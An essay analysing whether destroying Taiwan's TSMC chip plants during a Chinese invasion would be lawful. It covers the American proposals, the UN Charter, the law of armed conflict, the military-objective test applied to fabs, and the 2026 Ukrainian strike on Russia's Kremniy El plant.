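# The law of war and sovereignty in destroying Taiwan's chip plants

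## The proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip plants and the law that applies

A fab, short for semiconductor fabrication plant, is a factory where machines build computer chips layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. In 2023 Taiwanese companies held 68 percent of the global market, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) alone made around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, which go into phones, cars and weapons. TSMC is now also building in Arizona, and Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) gives a US government figure of $265 billion for its American investments. But Taiwan's government intends to keep the company's best technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced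 technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

China regards Taiwan as a breakaway province and has not ruled out taking it by force. A successful invasion might give China control of Taiwan's chip plants, and several American writers and officials have argued that China should not get them intact. Whether destroying the plants would be lawful depends a great deal on who does it and who holds them at the time.

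### The proposals

McKinney and Harris (2021) set off the debate with *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal. They proposed deterring China through a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" rather than an American threat to go to war. The United States and Taiwan would plan it together, and Taiwan's leaders would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Because a threat to wreck one's own economy is hard to believe, McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger. Taiwan's leaders could also announce in advance that they would never let the industry pass to an adversary. Washington would prepare to evacuate the engineers and would organise sanctions, but it would not use force. The plan, they wrote, "hinges on the United States not taking any action" that China's leaders would read as an act of war. They cited as a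 precedent Sweden's similar threat about its iron mines, made to deter Nazi Germany.

The article left some room for misreading because it describes both governments making the plans. McKinney (2024) was blunter in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, insisting that the United States was never meant to act alone, only to support a decision by Taiwan's leaders. He complained of a disinformation campaign, driven by sources linked to China, which claimed that the United States meant to blow up TSMC and usually didn't mention that this would be a response to a Chinese invasion. By then he also favored a cleaner method. Bloomberg had reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which advanced fabs depend, could switch those machines off remotely. McKinney cautioned that China might first cut the fifteen cables that connect Taiwan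 to the internet.

In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". Asked in the same interview whether the plants would be gone, he replied that he could not imagine they would be intact, according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023). He compared the choice to Britain's destruction of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany, an attack that killed more than 1,000 sailors. That attack is a poor legal precedent because Britain acted before the UN Charter existed, and because a warship is a military object whoever sails it, while a chip plant mostly is not.

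On 2 May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, said one idea for deterring China was to tell it that "if you invade Taiwan, we are going to blow up TSMC" (The Washington Times, 2023). He added that this was an example and not necessarily the best strategy, and later accused the Chinese Communist Party of clipping the video selectively (Taipei Times, 2023). Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, immediately objected that the world economy would lose two trillion dollars within a year. Taiwan's defence minister responded that his forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News).

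Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official whom Trump nominated in late 2024 as under secretary of defense for policy, went furthest. In earlier posts collected by Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched and called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes" if China was taking over the island. The most important legal difference is that McKinney and Harris's plan leaves the choice to Taipei, while Colby would not, because this was "not just a Taiwanese decision".

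No American official appears to have made a new proposal to destroy the plants in 2026. The year's writing mostly revisits earlier remarks or debates related questions. yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese article on who would destroy TSMC in a war, recounts the American remarks and adds that O'Brien has since clarified three times that only the Chinese Communists would really do it. It also relays a Beijing social-media account's promises to TSMC after unification, including secure property rights and managerial independence. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting the fabs would be no reason for the United States to go to war.

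Whether bombing a captured fab would be lawful depends partly on whether China could run it. The law of armed conflict, the body of rules on how wars are fought, allows attacks only on military objectives, which must contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that China could not run a captured fab, because fabs need American machinery and support that Washington could withhold. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) adds that fabs also need Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution in time, as they did with an older generation of lithography. If China could not run the fab, bombing it would gain little, and even if McKinney is right, the gain may be years away.

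### Five cases

The proposals blur together several acts that the law treats differently. It helps to separate five of them.

1. **Taiwan demolishes plants it holds.** This is McKinney and Harris's plan. A government destroys property on territory it controls, and it is not obvious that the rules on attacking an enemy apply at all. The harder questions may concern its duties to its own people and to TSMC's owners.
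2. **The United States strikes them with Taiwan's consent.** Consent may dispose of the complaint that America used force against Taiwan, provided that someone with authority gave it. It does nothing for the workers inside the building.
3. **The United States strikes them without Taiwan's consent.** American bombs now fall on the people America would be claiming to help. The main obstacle is the law on when a state may use force in the first place, and Taiwan's disputed statehood complicates it.
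4. **The United States strikes them after Chinese capture.** The plants are in enemy hands, which is the normal setting for the law of targeting. The argument shifts to whether a fab is a military objective and how many civilians would suffer.
5. **China strikes plants Taiwan holds.** Few of the Americans discuss this, but it is a useful check on everyone's reasoning. A test loose enough to let the United States bomb a fab for its economic value to China would also let China bomb the same fab for its value to Taiwan.

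O'Brien seems to have meant a strike around the time of capture. Moulton did not say when the plants would be destroyed or whether Taiwan would have agreed. Colby's remark about whose decision it is makes sense only if the United States might act without Taiwan's consent.

The remote shut-off is hard to place under the law of war because it could disable the machines without an explosion. Lawless's *The International Law Governing a U.S.-China "Great Power" Armed Conflict in Taiwan* treats it as fairly settled that the law of armed conflict covers cyber operations during a war already under way. It is much less clear whether a cyber operation can start one. The *Tallinn Manual*, the leading academic study of the subject, reports that its experts could not agree whether even Stuxnet, the malicious software that physically damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had done so.

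### The bodies of law

The **law on resort to force** governs whether a state may use force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter makes exceptions when the Security Council authorises force and when a state defends itself, or helps another defend itself, against an armed attack. Taiwan is not a UN member, and the Charter's self-defence clause refers only to members. *Taiwan Statehood (or not) and its Ramification for Armed Conflict* (Dutton et al., 2024) reports on a workshop of international lawyers, who also recognised an older right of self-defence outside the Charter. Taiwan could arguably claim that right and ask other states for help.

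Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as the use of force, and all these proposals are meant to work as threats. Taiwan would not be threatening force against another state by announcing that it would destroy its own factories. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if the threatened force would be unlawful. An American announcement that it would bomb the factories regardless of Taiwan's wishes might therefore be unlawful even before any attack.

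The **law of armed conflict**, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the fighting is done. Forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, and they must call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. As Lawless explains, these rules bind the aggressor and the defender equally. They begin to apply when states use armed force against each other, and on the usual view even a brief clash is enough. But when the United States bombed Syrian air bases in 2017, neither government acknowledged an armed conflict, and according to a 2010 International Law Association report, an armed conflict requires "fighting of some intensity". So it could be unclear whether the rules apply to one missile aimed at one fab in Taiwanese hands, though they would clearly apply to a strike on a fab full of Chinese troops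 in the middle of a war.

**Human rights law** is the set of duties a government owes to people under its authority, above all not to take life arbitrarily. These duties continue in wartime, although during combat the law of armed conflict largely determines which killings count as arbitrary. They matter most for Taiwan, because its own residents live near the plants that would be demolished. The United States has long held that its main human rights treaty does not apply outside its territory, a position many other governments and UN bodies reject.

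**Domestic law** covers who may give the order, what the legislature has to approve and whether the owners get compensation. An official who orders a strike without the authority to do so violates domestic law, even if the plant is a lawful target under international law.

The same act can be lawful under one of these headings and unlawful under another. If the United States destroyed a captured fab during a shift change while helping Taiwan defend itself, killing hundreds of workers for a trivial military gain, the attack would be unlawful even if the decision to fight was lawful. China could launch an illegal invasion and still comply with the law of war when it hit a particular military target. Taiwan's president could order a demolition that complies with the law of war but that no Taiwanese statute permits.

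### Which rules bind whom

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, has the most detailed rules on targeting of any treaty. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, China acceded on 14 September 1983. The United States signed on 12 December 1977 but has never ratified. Taiwan is not on the list and in practice cannot join, because the Protocol is open only to parties to the Geneva Conventions and most governments treat Beijing as the holder of China's seat there. Full UN membership is not required, since Palestine acceded in 2014 without it.

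| | Taiwan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Not a member | Member | Member |
| Geneva Conventions of 1949 | Not a party | Party | Party |
| Additional Protocol I | Not a party | Signed only | Party |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Not a party, but made it domestic law in 2009 | Party | Signed only |
| Customary law | Bound, on the prevailing view | Bound | Bound |

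China is a party to the Protocol, but Taiwan and the United States are not. Under Article 96, a party owes the Protocol's duties to an opponent outside the treaty only if that opponent accepts and applies its provisions. Unless Taiwan or the United States did so, the Protocol as a treaty would not govern how China fought them. If Japan or Australia joined the war, the Protocol would apply between that country and China, because both countries are parties.

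China could also argue that the Protocol does not apply, because it covers wars between states and Beijing calls Taiwan an internal affair. On that view, an invasion would be a civil war. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) expects that China might use this argument to deny that humanitarian law applies at all, which would be wrong, since Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions sets minimum rules for internal conflicts. Calling the war internal would also have a limited effect on the rules for bombing. Dutton et al. note that the vast majority of the rules now apply to both kinds of war, with notable exceptions for prisoner-of-war status, neutrality and the law of occupation. Occupation law matters here because it limits what an invader may do with captured factories. In any case, fighting between American and Chinese forces would be a conflict between states, whatever Beijing called its fight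 with Taipei.

Customary law fills most of these gaps. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. It then binds even states that never joined the treaty that contains it. The duty to spare civilian objects and the ban on excessive civilian harm both have this status, so American pilots would have to observe them even though the United States has not ratified the treaty. Taiwan's government tells its soldiers to follow the same body of law. The pocket card translated in Articles of War's *Taiwan's New Rules of Engagement* instructs them to obey humanitarian rules and to use only means that the law of armed conflict does not prohibit.

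Lawyers therefore use the Protocol's wording as the standard statement of what custom requires, even for countries outside it. This works well for the core rules but less well where states disagree about custom. The United States denies that the Protocol's special protection for the environment has become custom, and it counts some purely economic assets as military objectives where most states do not. Both disagreements matter for a chip plant, because it is full of toxic chemicals and its value is mainly economic.

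## When a chip plant is a military objective

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a fab is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A fab that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it.

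The same definition binds Taiwan and the United States as customary law. In *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law*, the final report of an International Law Association study group, Gill, Geiß and colleagues (2017) saw no reason to give states outside the Protocol more latitude than its parties.

### Contribution and advantage

"Military action" covers what the enemy's forces do to fight and to keep themselves supplied. An object's contribution to it may be indirect but can't be remote or speculative, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. Gill and colleagues set a somewhat stricter standard, "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". The US Defense Department's standard is looser. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Just Security's legal analysis of drone strikes on commercial computing centres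 in the Gulf in March 2026, quotes the department's Law of War Manual as holding that the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate". A tank factory would meet any of these standards, but a fab's contribution is less direct because its chips go into circuit boards, which go into radars, which go into aircraft. Lawyers applying different standards might well disagree about whether the fab contributes effectively.

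The advantage has to be military, and "definite" means concrete and perceptible rather than hypothetical. Weakening the enemy's forces counts, and Gill and colleagues accepted that targets can include factories "producing arms or goods for military use". Damaging an economy doesn't count by itself, nor does frightening a government into negotiating. An arbitral commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia wrote in 2005 that few military advantages were more evident than effective pressure to end a conflict, but Gill and colleagues rejected this because it would allow purely political gains to count. So the United States could not justify bombing TSMC as a lesson to Beijing, and it could invoke the shock to China's economy only through its disputed view that war-sustaining objects are lawful targets.

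Legal writers disagree about whether destroying an object that contributes to an army's operations necessarily gives its opponent a military advantage. The scholar Yoram Dinstein writes that the advantage follows "almost automatically" from the contribution. Gill and colleagues rejected this, except perhaps for inherently military things like weapons. They gave the example of an internet router that carries military traffic. If an attacker destroys it, the data immediately takes another path, and the attacker may gain nothing. According to the Just Security article on the Amazon strikes, however, a strike on one of several data centres holding the same military data still offers a definite advantage, though a small one.

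Nobody can reroute a chip production line in an instant, but armies can stockpile chips, and another fab can sometimes make the same design. The military advantage of striking a plant therefore depends on the enemy's stockpile and where else it can buy chips.

### Nature, location and use

An object is military by nature if its inherent character serves the fighting. A warplane qualifies even while it sits in a hangar. A fab hardly could, because its machines print whatever circuit the customer has designed, and can make phone parts in one batch and radar parts in the next. A manual on air and missile warfare that a group of experts drafted at Harvard in 2009 lists armaments factories as military by nature, and adds that ordinary factories can become so in certain circumstances. Gill and colleagues unanimously rejected that addition, because in their view an ordinary factory becomes a target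 only through what the enemy does with it. A plant that made nothing but missile chips might count as an armaments factory, but TSMC's plants would not, because TSMC is a contract manufacturer with customers such as Apple and Nvidia.

This matters because an object's use can end, unlike its nature. A fab that stops making military chips becomes a civilian object again unless there is good evidence that the work will resume. An attacker relying on old intelligence could therefore bomb a civilian factory.

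Location covers sites that an army must hold or deny to its enemy, such as a bridge on a supply route. A fab beside the only road off a landing beach might qualify regardless of the chips it makes, but the attacker would still have to show what it gained by destroying the building.

That leaves use and purpose. Use means the object's current function. Purpose means the enemy's intended future use, and matters mainly for a plant that an invader has taken or is about to take. Soldiers can turn a fab into a military objective, whatever it produces, by putting an air-defence battery on its roof or a headquarters in its offices. Otherwise, whether a fab qualifies by use depends on where its chips go.

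A large civilian output does not protect a plant in military use. Gill and colleagues wrote that it makes no difference whether the military share exceeds half. A power station that supplies an enemy command post is a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes, according to Just Security. By the same reasoning, a fab that used nine-tenths of its capacity for phone chips would lose its protection if the remaining tenth made guidance chips for the enemy's missiles. The law has only two categories, civilian object and military objective, so "dual-use", a common label for such places, is not a separate legal category. Civilian losses count at a later step, when the attacker weighs them against the military gain.

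### One building at a time

The test for a military objective applies to individual objects, not to whole industries. In Just Security's example, Ukraine may not declare Russia's energy sector a military objective. Similarly, deciding that one bridge qualifies does not settle whether another does. Nobody could lawfully list "TSMC" or "Taiwan's chip industry" as a target.

Gill and colleagues applied this to each building separately, even where a word like "factory" or "compound" covers several. If the enemy uses only one building for military work, only that one is a military objective, and in doubtful cases the attacker should draw the boundary as narrowly as is reasonable. A large TSMC site has several production buildings along with offices, chemical stores and electrical equipment, and a planner would need a reason for attacking each. The substation that powers a missile-chip line might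 qualify as well as the line itself, but the staff canteen wouldn't.

Most of the study group thought that a whole building becomes a lawful target even if military work occupies only part of it. A minority, one of whom wrote Just Security's article on infrastructure, thought the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that. The whole group opposed letting an attacker's technology determine what counts as a military objective, because armies with precise weapons would then have to follow stricter rules than those without.

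This disagreement probably matters less for a fab than for an apartment block. Wafers for different customers pass through the same machines in a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air, so an attacker could not target the military production separately. The disagreement could still matter for an office wing or a research laboratory under the same roof.

### The strike on Kremniy El

On 10 March 2026, Ukrainian aircraft struck a chip plant, Kremniy El in the Russian city of Bryansk, with Storm Shadow cruise missiles. Six earlier attacks on the plant had limited effect, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant*. Storm Shadow carries a much heavier warhead than the drones Ukraine had used before, and it breaks through the structure before exploding inside. Tsybulska's *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most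 irreplaceable weapons factory* cites a Radio Liberty report that even a hard shock to the building, without a direct hit, would make it impossible to keep a cleanroom running.

The plant's regular production was at 500 nanometres, a generation from the mid-1990s, while TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres. Tsybulska points out that a cruise missile needs a rugged chip that handles guidance signals reliably, rather than a fast processor. She lists Iskander and Kalibr missiles, the Pantsir, S-300 and S-400 air-defence systems and two types of intercontinental missile among the weapons that used the plant's parts.

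According to Militarnyi, about 90 percent of the plant's output goes to Russia's defence ministry. The Moscow Times, citing local media, reported that the ministry bought "virtually all" of it. President Zelensky said the plant made control systems for every type of Russian missile, The Kyiv Independent reported. But the pro-Kremlin outlet Mash described the target as a plant making chips for mobile devices, according to The Insider. Even if the plant did make phone chips, it would still be a military objective if it also made chips for missiles.

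Estimates differ mainly on how long the damage will last. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, Ukraine's General Staff expected production to stop for about six months. OSW noted at the time that no satellite images had yet confirmed the damage. Analysts who later examined such images counted at least five hits on building No. 4, a key production hall, and thought the workshop inside was almost completely destroyed. Tsybulska cites another outlet that expected the damage to last years, since sanctions prevent Russia from ordering new equipment.

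The number of dead is much less certain. The regional governor first reported 6 killed and 37 injured. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, he then raised the number of injured to 42 and called the strike an "inhumane act" of terror. Later official figures put the dead at 7. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* gives 47 wounded and reports that only one of the seven dead worked at the plant. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the missiles arrived during a shift change, when many of the roughly 1,800 employees were on site. Residents' estimates of the workers killed range from 17 to 200, and one Telegram channel reported about 30 missing. Nobody has confirmed these figures, and the highest looks like rumour, but the official count is probably too low.

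On the published facts, the main production hall was very likely a military objective. It made parts for missiles that Russia was firing at Ukraine, so its contribution to military action was about as clear as a component factory's can be. Destroying it offered a concrete advantage because Russia would have trouble replacing the output. The plant's director had called it the sole supplier of components for many military products, and Tsybulska expects Mikron, the only large alternative, to fill only part of the gap. The shortage will build gradually because Russia has stockpiles, but under the American manual an advantage need not be immediate.

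Under the building-by-building rule, Ukraine needed a separate reason for each building it aimed at. EMPR's *Seven Strikes* reports that two further missiles hit other production buildings, and residents told local media that the administrative building was hit too, according to NV's *Ukrainian Storm Shadow strike hits Bryansk microchip plant, report says*. The plant-wide figure of 90 percent makes it likely, but not certain, that any given production hall did military work. If a missile aimed at building No. 4 went astray, the damage elsewhere would count as incidental harm. Whether the strike as a whole was lawful also depends on the precautions Ukraine took and on the expected harm to workers and neighbours.

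A contrasting case is a second Ukrainian attack, in July 2026, when long-range drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. Zelensky said the warehouses helped to supply sanctioned components for drones and navigation equipment. According to Just Security's analysis, the warehouses were military objectives if they regularly passed parts to military customers, even though most of the stock was presumably other consumer goods. Merely holding ordinary electronics that a drone maker might buy someday would have left them civilian objects. Each warehouse needed its own assessment, so proof that one was a military objective would not have justified hitting the other.

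Kremniy El is an easy case because nearly everything it made was for one military customer. TSMC is more like Wildberries.

### What TSMC makes for armed forces

The best-documented military link to Taiwan's chip plants is the field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that customers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. The F-35 fighter and the Javelin anti-tank missile both depend on FPGAs, according to the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*. The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Underwrites the US Defense Industrial Complex* (2021) reports that TSMC and a smaller Taiwanese firm, UMC, made most of the wafers for Xilinx, the American company that invented the FPGA. In Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says that TSMC's plants in Taiwan are the only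 source of certain advanced FPGAs that defence systems use widely.

TSMC may also have done more direct military work. HotHardware's *TSMC Under U.S. Pressure As Chip Supplier For Lockheed F-35 Lightning II* relays a report that the company made military-grade chips for American clients with classified uses. Washington was then pressing the company to move military production to the United States. To the extent that TSMC has done so, its plants in Taiwan matter less to American weapons than these sources suggest. There is much less evidence about the chips in Taiwan's own weapons.

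Military work is a small part of the chip business. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* gives estimates of $6.84 billion to $25 billion for defence and aerospace chips in 2023, or between 1 and 5 percent of a world market of $526.8 billion. The small share wouldn't protect a building where military work was done, but it makes such a building harder to identify.

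The plants most likely to qualify as military objectives are probably the older, less famous ones. Most FPGAs on the market come from older production lines, typically at 16 to 28 nanometres, and many designs stay in production for 20 years or more. TSMC's newest plants make 2-nanometre chips for customers such as Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD. So the plants that American writers most want to keep from China may have a weaker connection to existing weapons than the older plants do.

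### Whether a general-purpose chip is too remote

A defender of TSMC could reply that its work is too far removed from the fighting. The company sells wafers to a chip designer, which sells the finished chips to a contractor, which builds them into weapons. The same kind of FPGA also goes into Volvo's driver-assistance systems, AT&T's 5G network and Microsoft's data centres. The defender could argue that if making these chips counts as an effective contribution to military action, much of modern industry would count too.

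Finding a company's chip in a weapon proves very little about whom its factories work for. Frontliner reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found Taiwanese components in Russia's Izdeliye-30 cruise missile, along with parts from the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and other countries. It would be absurd to infer that the factories in all those countries were working for the Russian army.

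The reply goes too far, though, if it means that a component factory can never be a target. Critics of the war-sustaining theory object that export revenue is too remote because a government might spend it on anything. But a guidance chip becomes part of the missile, which can't fly accurately without it. Kremniy El also made components rather than weapons, and it would be strange if the plant had become immune from attack because its chips went to a circuit-board maker before reaching the missile factory.

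The Wildberries distinction seems the most sensible way to divide these cases. A fab that makes standard FPGAs for a designer's general stock resembles the warehouse of ordinary electronics, because nobody has yet committed those chips to an army. A fab that regularly runs a batch of military-grade parts for a missile programme is part of a military supply chain. A fab whose standard chips reach a weapons maker every month through a distributor falls between the two. The "proximate" and "need not be proximate" standards could lead to opposite conclusions about that fab, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

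Recent attacks on data centres raise the same problem with another general-purpose technology. According to Lawfare, Iran justified its strikes on centres in the Gulf by asserting that the American military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The Intercept (2026) suggested that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories. Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres, and Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examine those attacks in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*.

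Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes is more careful than the Iranian claim, and two of its points also apply to fabs. The first is that the particular building must itself serve the military, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not by itself make an Amazon data centre a target. Similarly, TSMC's sales to American defence contractors wouldn't justify hitting a fab that makes none of their chips. The second is that past service isn't enough. A data centre that once trained a military AI system does not remain a target after the training ends, and a fab does not become one because chips it made in 2019 are in jets flying today.

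### A Chinese strike on a plant Taiwan holds

If China invaded and cited the F-35 as its reason for bombing a TSMC plant, whether the plant was a military objective would depend first on whom China was fighting. A military objective must contribute to the enemy's military action, and Taiwan does not fly the F-35. As long as the United States stayed out of the war, chips for American jets would contribute nothing to the forces China was fighting. China would have a better argument if it cited the Javelin, which Taiwan's army has. Even so, it would need evidence that the plant was making parts for missiles on their way to Taiwan, and not just that Javelins contain FPGAs and TSMC makes FPGAs.

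If American forces joined the war, the chips in the F-35 and other American weapons would become relevant to whether a plant is a military objective. China's lawyers could quote Senator John Cornyn, who told the Senate that Taiwanese firms make the chips "used in our military's Joint Strike Fighter" (the F-35), according to Defense Daily. That would help China show some military use, but it doesn't identify which plants make the chips. Under the prevailing rule, an attacker must presume that an object is civilian if its status is in doubt, and can't bomb it to find out what it is used for. An Iranian broadcaster gave nearly that reason for the Amazon strikes, and Just Security pointed out that an attacker must establish an object's status before striking it.

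China would also have trouble showing a definite advantage, at least early on. A wafer can spend months in an advanced fab, and the chips then need packaging, testing and installation, often in other countries. A chip that TSMC started on the day of the invasion might not reach a weapon before the fighting ended. If China had blockaded the island, finished chips couldn't leave, so bombing the fab would cut off a supply that had already stopped. Russia's position in March 2026 was very different, because the war was in its fifth year and the missile factories were within driving distance of the chip plant.

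These obstacles could shrink. In a long war with the sea lanes open, American forces would use newly produced chips, and destroying the only source of a particular FPGA could ground aircraft for lack of spare parts. Taiwan might also direct a fab to make chips for its own drones and missiles and deliver them within days to factories on the island. That fab would closely resemble Kremniy El. Anyone who thinks Ukraine was entitled to hit the Kremniy El hall in Bryansk would have to accept that China could treat the Taiwanese fab as a military objective too, even if the invasion itself was illegal.

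On the public evidence, China would have no lawful ground for bombing TSMC's plants in general at the start of a war with Taiwan alone. It might later have lawful grounds to bomb particular buildings, subject to the limits on civilian harm.

### A captured plant that supplies Chinese forces

The same test applies if China captures a plant and the United States or Taiwan attacks it. A fab that regularly makes chips for Chinese missiles, radars or drones contributes effectively to military action, even if TSMC built it for civilian customers, Taiwanese engineers still run it and most of its output goes into phones.

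Destroying a captured fab might barely affect Chinese forces if it made the same chips as a dozen plants on the mainland. Missiles can work well with chips that are decades old, as the Kremniy El case shows, and China is already expanding its capacity to make older kinds, according to the Atlantic Council. An attacker would have a better case if the fab made something China could not easily get elsewhere. The most obvious example is advanced processors for military AI, which a 2-nanometre plant can make but older plants can't. Just Security accepts that disrupting the computing behind an enemy's AI-enabled operations can be a considerable military advantage. But the attacker would need to know that the processors were going to the armed forces, and roughly how soon losing them would affect those forces.

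All of this assumes a working fab with military customers. In the first weeks after capture, the plant is more likely to be idle, with its foreign suppliers gone and many of its engineers in hiding or abroad. An idle fab contributes nothing to military action through its present use, so an attacker would have to justify bombing it by how China intended to use it.

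## Whether expected capture or economic value makes a plant a lawful target

Most of the American proposals would destroy the plants because of what China might do with them later. That reason relies on an object's "purpose" under Article 52(2), meaning the enemy's intended future use of it. A different reason is that a captured plant would earn China money or strengthen its economy, and governments disagree about whether that can ever make the plant a lawful target.

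### What counts as purpose

The purpose criterion lets a commander attack a site before the enemy starts using it. If intelligence shows that an enemy brigade will put its headquarters in an empty hotel, the commander may bomb the hotel before the brigade arrives. Just Security calls the criterion militarily indispensable but easy to abuse, because an attacker can only infer future use and almost any building could serve an army someday.

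The attacker therefore needs evidence of the enemy's intent that is reliable enough for a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military purposes. This standard, which Just Security takes from Gill and colleagues' study group, excludes speculation, worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion to military use". The last exclusion matters most here because any working fab can make some chip that an army could use.

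The argument for keeping the plants out of Chinese hands has four premises:

1. China will capture the plant in working order.
2. China will be able to run it.
3. China will make chips for its armed forces there.
4. Those chips will reach Chinese forces soon enough to matter in the current war.

The first three premises concern intended use, and the fourth mostly concerns whether destroying the plant offers a definite military advantage. The argument fails if any of them is false, so doubts about each one compound. A planner who was 70 percent sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones held, would be only 24 percent sure of all four. At 90 percent each, the figure would be about 66 percent. The law sets no percentage, but Just Security describes the idea behind the criterion as acting on "a high degree of confidence", and 24 percent is far below that.

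### Capturing the plant

Before an invasion, capture is a forecast about a war that may never start. It remains uncertain during the landings, because Taiwan might hold. Once Chinese troops are a few kilometres from a plant and nobody can stop them, capture is close to certain. Nothing in the wording of Article 52(2) requires the enemy to hold an object already, so an attacker could in principle rely on purpose at that point. (Taiwan may not have to meet this test at all if it demolishes a plant it still controls.)

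The plant would be less likely to still be working. Shelling nearby could ruin a cleanroom, the power could fail, and ASML might have switched off its machines. If the plant is already useless, bombing it would gain very little.

Capture also differs from military use. When an invader takes a city, the schools and bakeries there remain civilian objects unless the invader's forces put them to military use.

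The case for striking a fab early is weaker because a fab can't be moved. A commander who must hit a convoy tonight or lose it has some excuse for acting on incomplete information, but the United States could watch a captured fab for weeks to see whether production restarted and where the chips went. China would probably bring in air defences in the meantime, which would make a later strike more dangerous, but that danger is not evidence of what China will make there.

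### Running the plant

In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that capturing TSMC would not let China make high-end chips. He said there was "no way TSMC can continue its production" without key foreign components such as ASML's equipment, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited Bloomberg. New American export rules took effect that same week. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped supplying the affected tools to Chinese chipmakers and began withdrawing staff from the plants of the Chinese memory maker YMTC.

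The YMTC case shows that foreign suppliers can leave within days, but not that the machines they leave behind stop working. YMTC stayed in business. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would adapt "with time" and objects that claims like Chen's "functioned almost as invitations to take TSMC".

If Chen is right, a captured plant is a civilian object, and bombing it would be unlawful even if everyone agreed that China had stolen it.

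If McKinney is right, the plant might eventually contribute, but he is writing about deterrence and wants China to face a certain loss "across a longer time horizon". A loss ten years away can still deter, but it is much harder to argue that inflicting it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker's legal case therefore weakens the longer Chinese engineers would need to make the plant contribute.

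The answer probably differs between plants. An older production line depends less on the scarcest foreign machines and might run for a while on stored parts and chemicals, but China can already make many of the same chips at home. A 2-nanometre plant makes chips that China would struggle to replace, but it also depends most on ASML. The plants China could restart soonest are therefore mostly the ones whose destruction would achieve the least.

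Finished chips are a possible exception, because they could be used without restarting a plant. If Chinese troops found a store of advanced processors and the army began shipping them to a weapons programme, that would be a reason to attack the store or the shipment, but not the fab next door.

### Making military chips in time

McKinney cites two Chinese writers to show that influential people in China want the plants. Chen Wenling, an economist and former State Council research director, called in June 2022 for seizing TSMC to ensure China's industrial security. Chen Feng, a columnist, called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard for China's economic transformation". McKinney concedes that such examples may not settle the matter. They are evidence against a military purpose, because both writers want the plants for China's economy.

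No public source appears to describe a Chinese plan to make military chips in a captured TSMC plant, though intelligence agencies may know more. Supporters of a strike could also argue that a China at war with the United States and cut off from foreign processors would surely give its own forces priority for any advanced chips it could make. This is a sensible guess and probably the best argument for the third premise, but the same reasoning covers every shipyard, steelworks and battery factory on the island.

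With evidence about the particular plant, a commander could rely on more than a guess that it would be put to military use. An order assigning the plant to military production or a contract with a missile maker would be enough. The arrival of army engineers with chip designs and photomasks might also be enough. Photomasks are the stencils that carry a design onto the wafer.

Even then, the chips have to arrive in time. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how long a captured fab would take to restart. After a restart, the first chips would still take months to reach any weapon. The fourth premise is almost certainly false in a war that both sides expect to end within weeks, but it could well be true in a war entering its second year. A plant that was a civilian object in the first month might therefore become a military objective later.

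### China's mobilization law

China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on 1 October 2026. The official text in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, with a rapid shift between peace and war. Once the state orders mobilization, Article 49 requires organisations with military production tasks to switch or expand production and deliver on time. Their suppliers of energy, materials, technology and software must serve them first.

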